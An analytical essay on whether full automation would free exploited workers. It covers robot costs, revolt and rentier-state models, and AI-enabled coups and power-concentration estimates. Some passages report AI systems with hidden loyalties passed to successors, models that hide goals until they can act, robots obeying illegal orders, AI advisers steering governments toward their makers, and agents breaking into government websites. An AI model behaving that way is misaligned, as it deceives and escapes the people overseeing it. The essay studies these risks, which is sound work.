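Robots are still a long way from doing all physical work. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that deliver packages, patrol public places and help in care homes. Some had recently finished half-marathons or unpacked groceries with little preparation. But hardware lagged behind software, and robots trained in simulations often failed to behave as intended in the real world. Tesla's humanoid robots have only just gone into production. Running a half-marathon is also easier for a machine than picking ripe strawberries all day without crushing them.

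Employers care about the cost per hour of useful work, and a robot's purchase price is only part of that. A hypothetical robot that costs $90,000 and lasts 6,000 working hours would cost $15 an hour, plus $3 for power, repairs and supervision, for a total of $18. A later model might cost $10,000 and last 20,000 hours, which is 50 cents an hour, plus 50 cents in running costs, for a total of $1. The table compares these two hypothetical robots with four workers, assuming that a robot works as fast as a person. The labour costs are round numbers for illustration.

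| Worker | Cost to the employer per hour | Is a robot at 18 dollars cheaper? | Is a robot at 1 dollar cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker in a rich country | 25 dollars | Yes | Yes |
| Factory worker in a middle-income country | 6 dollars | No | Yes |
| Garment worker in a poor country | 1.50 dollars | No | Yes |
| Bonded worker at a brick kiln | 50 cents | No | No |

Faster robots would make it cheaper to replace workers, but the lowest-paid would still be replaced last. A robot that costs 18 dollars an hour and works four times as fast as a person does an hour's human work for 4.50, which is cheap enough to replace the factory worker but not the garment worker. The workers who have the strongest claim to relief, and who are exploited on every account of exploitation, would therefore be the last to get it.

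The cotton picker spread in roughly this order. Grove and Heinicke calculated growers' cost of harvesting a pound of cotton by hand and by machine, in cents at 1960 prices. The last column, from Heinicke and Grove, gives the year when the average state in the region first harvested a tenth of its crop by machine.

| Region | 1949: hand | 1949: machine | 1964: hand | 1964: machine | A tenth by machine |
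|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 13.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 1951 |
| Mississippi Delta | 11.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 1953 |
| Southeast | 10.7 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 1960 |

Machines took over last in the Southeast, where hand picking was cheapest in 1949, but cheap labour was only part of the reason. Machine picking also cost 4.2 cents more there than in the West, a bigger gap than the 2.4-cent difference in hand-picking costs. Cheap labour can still slow mechanisation. Even in the West, a government programme that brought in Mexican contract workers did so for a time.

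Conditions could get worse for the worst-paid workers before robots reach them. People who lose better jobs will compete for the remaining work, which lowers wages and makes robots less attractive to the employers who still hire people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which is not about robots, suggests a further danger. If a factory in the city closes, a bonded worker has fewer jobs to escape to, so her employer can treat her worse. Falling prices for what she makes would counteract this, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

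A defender of the second premise can answer that the order in which robots replace workers hardly matters if it all happens quickly. If the cost of a robot fell from 18 dollars an hour to 1 dollar in five years, the garment worker would wait five years longer than the warehouse worker, after centuries of bad jobs. This is a reasonable answer for the garment worker, but it doesn't help the kiln worker, whom even the cheaper robot would not replace. Governments could help her by enforcing the law, since the threat of prison would make a robot at 1 dollar an hour much more attractive to an owner who keeps bonded workers. But police who are willing to enforce the law could free her today.

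### The workers behind AI

AI also creates bad jobs, such as labelling images, rating chatbot answers and sorting through disturbing material to train AI systems. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that AI supply chains rely heavily on insecure data work and gig work, most of it in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich countries capture the value. They cite earlier research for this and do not estimate how many people do such work or what they earn, and insecure work isn't always exploitative.

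The same article mentions mining materials for AI hardware, which could turn out to be the closest modern equivalent of picking cotton for the gin. The computing power used to train leading models doubled every five or six months between 2010 and 2024, and all of it runs on chips and cables made from mined metal. If a miner digs up some of that metal by hand for very little pay, an AI boom makes his work more valuable to whoever controls the mine, but he gains from this only if he is free to work for somebody else.

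One reply is that machines will take over these jobs too. This is convincing for data work, which is mental work, since AI systems can already grade answers and write training examples. Mining will probably take longer to automate because it is physical and the lowest-paid miners are the hardest for robots to undercut. The claim that full automation would end exploitation in the supply chain therefore still holds, but AI may well add to that exploitation in the meantime.

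### Who has a claim on the output

Most people get their share of an economy's output through wages, while others get it from property or tax-funded government payments. Full automation would eliminate wages. Barnett and colleagues expect investments and state payments to replace them, which is at least possible for an American with a pension fund and a vote. But the kiln worker owns nothing, and her government may not collect enough tax to pay her much.

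Perlo and colleagues imagine a rich businesswoman who buys a fleet of the latest humanoid robots while people without capital have to rent theirs. They warn that everyone else could come to depend on robot owners for goods and services. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects mass unemployment and soaring profits, with most people ending up worse off. He blames capitalism for this, not AI, in a remark that O'Neill and colleagues quote. He is right that the machines do not determine who owns them. So the second premise, even if true, implies only that nobody will exploit these workers. Whether they would have enough to eat depends on a scheme for sharing the output, which the premise does not include.

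The problem is worse between countries than within them. In a poor country that sews shirts for export, the factories pay wages and earn the foreign money that buys imported fuel and medicine. If a robot can sew for 1 dollar an hour, a clothing company may as well put it near the shops in Europe or America. The savings then go to the company's owners and customers, and the tax goes to the government where the robot stands. The woman who preferred the sweatshop to the farm has no vote in that country and no claim on its budget. O'Neill and colleagues note that even low estimates of AI's economic effects, with little change in world output or employment, include a rise in inequality between countries.

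The best argument on the other side is that poor countries could benefit from cheap robots too. A government that could buy robots for 10,000 dollars each might use them to build houses and clinics and grow food, and would then depend less on exports. But it would have to find the money just as its export earnings were disappearing, and someone abroad would have to be willing to sell. Countries with valuable minerals would still have something to offer, but a country whose main export was cheap labour might have nothing.

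## How being needed has protected ordinary people

Rulers who expect to suffer if people refuse to work have a reason to keep them reasonably content. People whose work nobody needs may have little of this leverage, just as a country with nothing to export has little to bargain with abroad.

### What people could refuse to do

The simplest case is a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. A general strike there would presumably cost owners a great deal within days. Taxpayers can hide their income or stop paying, and no government has enough inspectors to pursue everyone at once. Soldiers matter most in a serious confrontation, and some may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives. Even a clerk can obstruct a cruel order by losing the paperwork.

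Rulers also had reasons to make people more useful, and doing so often made those people harder to rule. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers built schools and extended political rights. They think this kind of investment was a large part of why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a much older example, in which the need for soldiers depended on the available weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could be armed with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Once people learned to work iron, a state could arm much of its population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

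Being needed gives people leverage over a ruler only if they can also refuse, whether by leaving, striking or fighting. Planters needed their slaves and landlords needed their serfs, but that need alone did not protect the slaves or serfs.

### When revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned this idea into a theory of democracy. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. In his lectures *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (2026), Acemoglu derives the condition under which the elite has reason to fear revolution.

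Suppose the rich receive a share *θ* of all income, which leaves 1 − *θ* for everybody else. A revolt permanently destroys a share *μ* of what the economy can produce, and the rebels divide the remaining 1 − *μ* among themselves. In the basic model revolts always succeed, so a revolt pays if

1 − *μ* > 1 − *θ*, or more simply *θ* > *μ*.

If the rich take half of all income and a revolt would destroy 30% of output, revolting would raise the rebels' income from 50% of the old output to 70%.

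People can organise a revolt only now and then, so if the rich buy the rebels off, they have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Suppose the danger returns in one year out of ten on average, and people value income next year at 95% of income this year. In Acemoglu's model, payments that the rich make only in dangerous years are then worth 14.5% of permanent ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). That may be too little to stop the revolt. Giving people the vote is a more believable promise, because voters can set taxes in the quiet years too.

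Real revolts often fail. Let *π* be the chance of success, and assume that a failed revolt leaves the rebels with nothing. A revolt then pays on average if

*π*(1 − *μ*) > 1 − *θ*

The table applies this to four hypothetical societies. In all of them a revolt destroys 30% of output, so *μ* is 0.3.

| Who works and who fights | *θ* | *π* | Rebels' expected share, *π*(1 − *μ*) | Share without revolt, 1 − *θ* | Does revolt pay? |
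|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Machines work, people fight | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.05 | Yes |
| People work, machines fight | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.5 | No |
| Machines do both | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.05 | No |

Automating work makes revolt more tempting, because people who receive 5% of income have little to lose. A revolt needs a 71% chance of success to be worthwhile in the first society, but only 7% in the last. However, automating the army and police reduces the chance of success to 2%, which is too low for a revolt to be worthwhile.

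In the second row, machines replace workers well before they replace soldiers. Rulers would then face a poor and angry population, and their army might side with it. People could use this last period of strong leverage to demand shares in the machines or better constitutional protection. If machines replaced soldiers first, people could still strike but would lose the threat of revolt. Robots are behind other kinds of AI, so machines are less likely to replace infantry soon. But surveillance needs few robots and could reduce *π* much earlier.

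The model leaves out a good deal. Most people would rather live on a small income than risk being shot for a larger one, even if the gamble pays better on average. Each person would also prefer that others did the fighting, since everyone shares the proceeds. The model treats this problem of organising as part of why revolt is possible in some years and hopeless in others. Full automation might also change how much damage a revolt does. If owners could disable their machines remotely, *μ* would be close to 1, and even a successful revolt would win little more than broken machines.

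Acemoglu also lets the elite choose repression, which destroys a share of everyone's income, including the elite's. The elite represses when that costs it less than sharing power. Higher inequality makes repression more attractive, because poorer voters would choose higher taxes on the rich. Democracy emerges in this model only at intermediate levels of inequality, because nobody threatens to revolt in a very equal society and the elite prefers repression in a very unequal one. Full automation could make democracy less likely to emerge, both by raising inequality and by making repression cheaper.

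### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states and large organisations, look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and run honest courts. It loses this financial reason once AI earns the money instead.

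Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to be poorer and worse governed than one would expect. A state that lives mainly on such income is called a rentier state. In 2022 the average rich country got 11.5% of its government revenue from corporate taxes, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' tax revenues to start looking like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

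A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce, shows how quickly this could happen. The most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and *ε* measures how sensitive taxable work is to the tax. If *ε* is 1 and capital gets 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of national income. If capital gets 95%, they can raise less than 5%, and a government that wanted to keep spending would have to tax the machines or their owners.

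Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and somebody still has to guard the wells and staff the ministries. AI would not run out and could replace the guards and officials too. In reply to the common objection that people will always want some human workers, such as teachers, Drago and Laine argue that a government with no use for educated citizens will have no incentive to fund the schools. They also worry that a country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind countries that did not.

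The last point seems weaker than the others. If AI made a country ten times as rich, it could support everybody decently with a small part of its income, and the loss of competitiveness might be slight. Moral beliefs also affect what governments do, and Drago and Laine themselves count them, along with greater wealth, among the reasons states have come to care more about people. They show that one of the reasons, rulers' need for people, would disappear, and it is the only one that also works on rulers who don't care about them.

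### Losing control without a coup

The intelligence curse benefits whoever owns the AI, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that need not benefit any humans. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because all three need human workers, officials and audiences to function. We have never seen them operate without needing people, so it is easy to underestimate how much that need makes them serve us.

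In this account, people can lose power without anyone seizing it. A company lets AI make more decisions because its competitors do. A government uses AI to draft laws and run services because this is cheaper, and politicians increasingly take the AI's advice on what the law should be. People may still vote, but the officials they elect understand and control less and less of what the state does. In the milder version, people are rich and safe but have no say in how things are run. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford food.

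Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxed AI to give everyone an income, it would protect people from the owners of the machines but leave them dependent on the government. Citizens have had economic leverage over the state because they funded it, and they would lose that leverage if the state paid them instead and could threaten to stop. This makes it harder to repair the second premise with a universal income.

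*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why things would drift in this direction better than it explains how far they would go. Governments regularly restrict profitable things, including child labour, and could require human decisions in courts or ministries. The reply is that countries with such rules will lose to countries without them, but how much they would lose depends on how much worse the human decisions were. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability. The outcome they describe is also not quite rule by a few, since the people at the top might have little control either, though this may not make much difference to the kiln worker.

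### Riots, petitions and the vote

If fear of revolt made rulers share power, the effect should be visible in history. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany came just before democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The timing suggests that fear played a part, but the same ideas were spreading through all of these countries, and the reforms might have come anyway.

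*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) provides a better test. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm labourers took part in thousands of disturbances known as the Swing riots. The 1831 election that followed was in effect a referendum on widening the vote, with the Whigs in favour and most Tories against. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Allowing for earlier support for the Whigs, local patronage and other differences, each extra riot nearby went with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of seats.

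The evidence suggests that riots were not simply more common in places that were already turning against the Tories. Support for the Whigs had not been unusually high in places with more riots in the 1830 election, before the riots peaked, and riots more than fifty kilometres away made no clear difference. The unrest also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where it began. When Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate the part of the rioting unrelated to local politics, they found an even larger effect.

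They conclude from their more cautious estimate that the riots explain about half of the Whigs' gain, but their figures imply 38%. The Whig share rose 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, and they attribute 5.2 of those points to the riots. This is still a large effect for a few months of rioting by people who mostly could not vote.

The rioters gained little. The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers were not among the new voters. The Whigs who passed it had also used force against the riots. So one group's leverage can win rights for another, in this case mainly property owners in the towns.

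The members of Parliament who voted on the bill seem to have been less frightened than the electors. The House of Commons had passed it by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831, before the election. The prime minister, Charles Grey, had said that he wanted reform in order "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* analysed that vote and found that petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than fear of revolution. Violence in the towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none. One possible reason members were less frightened than electors is that most of them did not live in the places they represented, so they did not see the barns burn.

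Similar evidence comes from modern Africa, where drought often leads to riots. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) reports that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought helps isolate the effect of riots because no government can cause one, although it could also weaken a government in other ways, such as by reducing its revenue. The result also fits the argument in Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) that people are readier to revolt in hard times because they have less to lose.

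Peaceful protest does not require anyone to defeat an army of robots, but it still depends on rulers needing people. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan have argued, as Aidt and Franck mention, that non-violent movements were instrumental in bringing democracy to several countries in the 1990s. A peaceful crowd cannot force a ruler out by itself, however. It succeeds when shops close, officials stay at home and the police decide not to shoot, and full automation would remove that leverage. A petition can also work by persuading someone, and persuasion would survive automation better than a strike, as long as the people in charge were open to it.

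### Whether oil money corrupts governments

Nobody can study a country that has stopped needing its people's work, so writers on AI use oil states instead. Early studies mostly compared countries and found that dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these comparisons do not show that oil was the cause. A badly run country may depend on oil because nothing else there makes money, and a third factor, such as a region's history, may explain both the oil dependence and the dictatorship.

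They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more democratic, as its oil income grows. According to Andersen and Ross's summary, these comparisons showed no sign of this, even in simple graphs of individual countries.

This is a serious challenge, but the long period it covers is a weakness as well as a strength. For much of that time, foreign companies controlled the oil in many poor countries and kept much of the money, and revenue that a ruler never receives can't make him less dependent on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross argues in *Politics of the resource curse* that researchers have learned about all they can from the usual data, which have one observation per country per year. He is more hopeful about comparing regions within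 a country, where the data are often better.

Two countries with similar oil wealth can also turn out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths, a slightly narrower measure, fell only from 263 to 109. (Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with these figures.)

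Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil share the revenue when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the sultan of Oman did. This supports the revolt model, and it makes the oil analogy more worrying for AI. Because of oil, the sultan didn't need taxpayers, but he still had to worry about rebels. Drago and Laine doubt that an autocrat with advanced AI would have to, because such a ruler could spot nearly every plot and might have drones that no uprising could beat. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can later break the deal, which is also the problem in Acemoglu's model.

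The dispute about oil can settle only part of the question. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right that rulers who need fewer taxpayers are no more likely to be dictators, those rulers still needed soldiers, police and officials.

### Cameras and police in China

The evidence about police is more direct. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China, where local police buy it from private companies. The study combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, its police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

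It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest, since police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but has nothing to do with the police. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for policing. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places having fewer protests.

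Police forces that bought more of the technology also went on to hire fewer officers and had more of their staff working at desks. This is a small, measurable case of a government needing fewer people to control the rest. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a company had produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary customers, so repression helped to pay for better AI.

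Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. Their results concern local protests, and a system that discourages a march about unpaid wages might fail against a national uprising. China also still employs an enormous number of police officers and soldiers, any of whom could refuse an order. But the AI they studied dates from the 2010s and was only meant to recognise faces.

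### Norway and the power of the vote

The best counterexample to both curses is Norway, which found oil and is still a democracy, with a national fund worth more than 300,000 dollars per person. The usual explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

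Drago and Laine think that few countries could copy Norway. This matters a lot for China and other countries without free and fair elections, but less for the United States, which was a democracy long before it had any AI companies. Even Norway still gets most of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and its tax office. Its example shows that good institutions can survive when citizens lose some of their leverage, but no country has tested whether they can survive when citizens lose all of it.

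A different reply is that voters don't need to be useful. Pensioners produce little, seldom fight and receive a great deal of public money, and politicians are terrified of them. If a vote protects a retired bus driver, it could protect a whole country of retired bus drivers. This is probably the strongest argument against the intelligence curse. Some explanations of how people got the vote also have nothing to do with fear. One that Acemoglu discusses is that a wider vote could make it harder for politicians to buy support with favours, which some members of the elite found expensive. (Another is that owners wanted better-educated workers, and full automation would remove that reason.)

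But pensioners vote in countries where other people work and serve in the army, so their case does not show that a vote is enough by itself. Acemoglu points to the American South, where landowners kept repressing Black workers after the Civil War even though Black men had gained the vote. In Acemoglu's model of this, a few landowners can spend money on lobbying and other kinds of influence. When democracy gives citizens an advantage, the landowners spend just enough more to cancel it. They are also more likely to get their way when there are fewer of them, because each has more at stake. Votes do make a difference if something limits how much influence the landowners can buy.

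In that model, landowners want power because it lets them keep wages down. Full automation would remove this motive, much as southern landowners had less reason to oppose welfare programmes once machines picked the cotton. The owners of AI might therefore care less about politics than the landowners did, but they would still care about taxes, and nearly all the tax would have to come from them once nobody earned a wage.

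Someone also has to enforce an election result. When a president loses and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether guards, generals and civil servants keep obeying him. They have usually had good reasons not to, including their own futures under the next government. Machines in those jobs would have no such reasons unless someone built them in, so whether the president left would depend on whose commands the machines followed.

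## How a small group could take control, how likely it is and how long it could last

Rule by a few requires that nobody outside the group can check or remove it, and it is doubtful that any ruler in history has achieved this. A president who loses an election and stays in office because the army's robots obey him has staged a coup, but he has not yet established rule by a few. He will eventually die, and before then another country could invade or the engineers who maintain the robots might turn against him.

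### What rule by a few is not

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for the extreme case. AI must give one actor or a small group its power, that actor or group must severely disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Great inequality does not meet the last condition. The three richest men in the world are together worth around a trillion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, but governments can still tax them. Monopoly does not meet it either. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Both companies could seriously harm an AI developer, but they cannot overrule a court.

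Ordinary dictatorship comes closer to the definition but still differs from it, because dictators can be removed. A mild ruler whom nobody could ever remove would fit better than a cruel one who could be overthrown. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but the Vietnamese army drove it out of the capital within weeks of invading.

Whether the group rules one country or the world also matters. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so a group that seized even the most powerful government would still be far from ruling the world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup in whichever country leads in AI could be the first step towards ruling the rest. If a group ruled only a small country, its own people could still be unable to remove it, but foreigners probably could.

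### Taking over a state

In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers do not want to shoot each other, and they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make every soldier believe that the others have already accepted the coup, for instance by announcing victory on the radio. A tenth of an army can seize a country this way while the rest, who may prefer the old government, do nothing. The plotters still need people's cooperation afterwards, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it.

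Mature democracies rarely have military coups. They are more vulnerable to what Davidson calls executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power a few at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become an authoritarian state by 2020.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three things about advanced AI that would make both kinds of coup easier. The simplest is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which to follow when the two conflict. The head of state ends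 up with an army that will sometimes follow illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve the public while working for somebody else. The danger grows once AI systems design their own successors, because each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that control weapons. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the inspectors have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. Researchers have already made models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these were laboratory demonstrations, far short of secretly controlling an army.

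The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might have access to millions of AI systems that are better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else has only weaker ones. They could then plan a takeover without recruiting any employees, who might go to the press. They could also use the systems to create hidden loyalties that nobody else could find.

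Davidson thinks a coup by a company would still face serious technical obstacles. A real army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in different machines, and a company that makes a general-purpose model would not directly control any of them. It would have to influence all these systems without being caught by military inspectors, who already worry about foreign spies. Davidson does not know whether that is possible. A head of government has an easier task, because he already commands the army. Davidson thinks current US law might even allow robots that simply obey the commander in chief.

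### Taking over without a coup

80,000 Hours also describes economic routes to rule by a few. One is much like the intelligence curse, in which governments stop needing their citizens' taxes. Another is that one country or company simply outgrows everybody else. If the leader's economy grows at a rate *g* a year and the rest of the world's at *r*, the ratio between them after *t* years is

*R* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))<sup>*t*</sup>

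where *R* is the ratio at the start. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30% a year while everyone else manages 3%. It would have 99% of world output after about 25 years. A company that started with 1% would need about 40 years. These are very fast growth rates by any historical standard, and yet rivals would have decades in which to copy the technology, buy it or go to war over it. If the leader doubled its economy every year, the country would need less than nine years, and the threat would be much more serious. 80,000 Hours itself calls these routes quite speculative.

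In the informational route, a small group takes control by keeping people from noticing what is happening or agreeing on how to respond. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, by design or by accident. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems supply a government council with its forecasts, security and advice. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's models predict economic collapse. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, made by Apex or its merger partner, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 in the scenario, the executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to.

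In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar future in which Americans still vote. Candidates compete to offer the nicest material benefits, voters go along with it because they are getting rich, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This would be a badly corrupted democracy if voters could still elect somebody who broke up the companies, but rule by a few, with elections for show, if the companies could always prevent that.

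Informational control seems less likely than the other routes to produce rule by a few on its own, and 80,000 Hours agrees. But it could keep people from stopping a takeover by another route in time. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe differs from these routes because it might end with no human in power.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that one company might. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so none has a decisive advantage. But a lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If the leader is three months ahead when AI takes over AI research, and research then goes ten times as fast, that lead becomes equal to two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

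Governments might then be able to defend themselves against the leading company's AI only by using that company's AI. If the company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, Cotra compares a government relying on them to one run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

This argument depends on strong feedback in AI research, where each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If each round of improvement brings half as much progress as the one before, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first, and the laggards soon catch up. If each round brings 20% more than the last, progress accelerates until something runs short, such as chips or electricity. 80,000 Hours lists weak feedback among the reasons power might stay spread out. Nobody knows which case is closer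 to the truth, and Cotra says a great deal depends on it.

Governments also have armies, courts and control of the electricity supply, and could use them well before a company was strong enough to resist. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thinks it much more likely that the US government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. This would prevent rule by a company but could give the president a lot of power over the best AI.

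A government that is able to stop AI companies may not want to. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that on 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. It left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of two US government bodies. This suggests that the government may be slow to act while the companies are still weak enough to stop, though it does not prove that the government would let a company seize power.

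Several near-equal companies would be a better protection. If three of them sell similar systems, a government, court or opposition party can switch suppliers, and no company can charge whatever it likes. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, is hopeful that cheap AI could help citizens check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help voters whose votes still count, but it would not protect them from a group with an automated army.

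Fear of misalignment might also deter would-be rulers, because an AI system that helped them stage a coup could turn on them afterwards. This deterrent disappears once people solve alignment or think they have.

### The estimates

The most detailed published estimate, *Paths to extreme power concentration* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nonplus (Forethought newsletter, 26 November 2026), gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government would probably notice the danger and could stop them.

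The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. The overall chance is therefore

*P*(rule by a few) = *s* × *a* × 0.23 + *x*

where *s* is the chance of superintelligence this century, *a* is the chance of solving alignment if it arrives, and *x* is the chance that rule by a few comes about in some other way. Someone who thinks that *s* is 80% and *a* is 50% gets 9.2% plus *x*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose views Rodriguez summarises, expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, so he would presumably choose a much lower *a*. The value of *x* is probably small but not zero, because a surveillance state might become unremovable with AI well short of superintelligence.

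As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses, an aligned system is less likely to turn on humanity but is also a better tool for anyone who wants to rule. In the example above, raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 90% raises the first part of the total from 9.2% to 16.6%. Without alignment everybody may die, so this increase is not an argument against it.

Anyone weighing the case for going ahead should probably use the risk conditional on alignment succeeding, about 23%, rather than the lower figure that includes futures in which alignment fails. Machines that do not reliably do what people intend are unlikely to free anyone from bad work, so the gain depends on alignment too.

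The number is very uncertain, and nonplus gives wide ranges. It combines nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into parts can expose mistakes, but it does not add data. The limit of 25 people is also arbitrary, since it includes a ruling committee of 24 but excludes one of 30, which would be hardly any different for everybody else.

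Davidson said on AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that some steps were fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligence, while perhaps two others had a chance of about 40% each. Those were that a leader would do something really egregious and that it would work. Two steps at 40% give 16%, compared with 9% if each were 30% and 25% if each were 50%. As he talked, he began to think his figure should be higher, because he ought to add the risk from companies to the risk from presidents. He thinks countries like China and Russia are at greater risk, since their rulers have already removed most of the checks on their power.

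An older estimate comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government, one that tries to control every part of life, would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Conditions | Probability |
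|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, and solved alignment | About 23% |
| nonplus | The same, through company leaders only | The same | About 8% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None stated | About 10% |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | None | 5% |
| Caplan | The same | Number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
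| Caplan | The same | Only one country remains | 25% |

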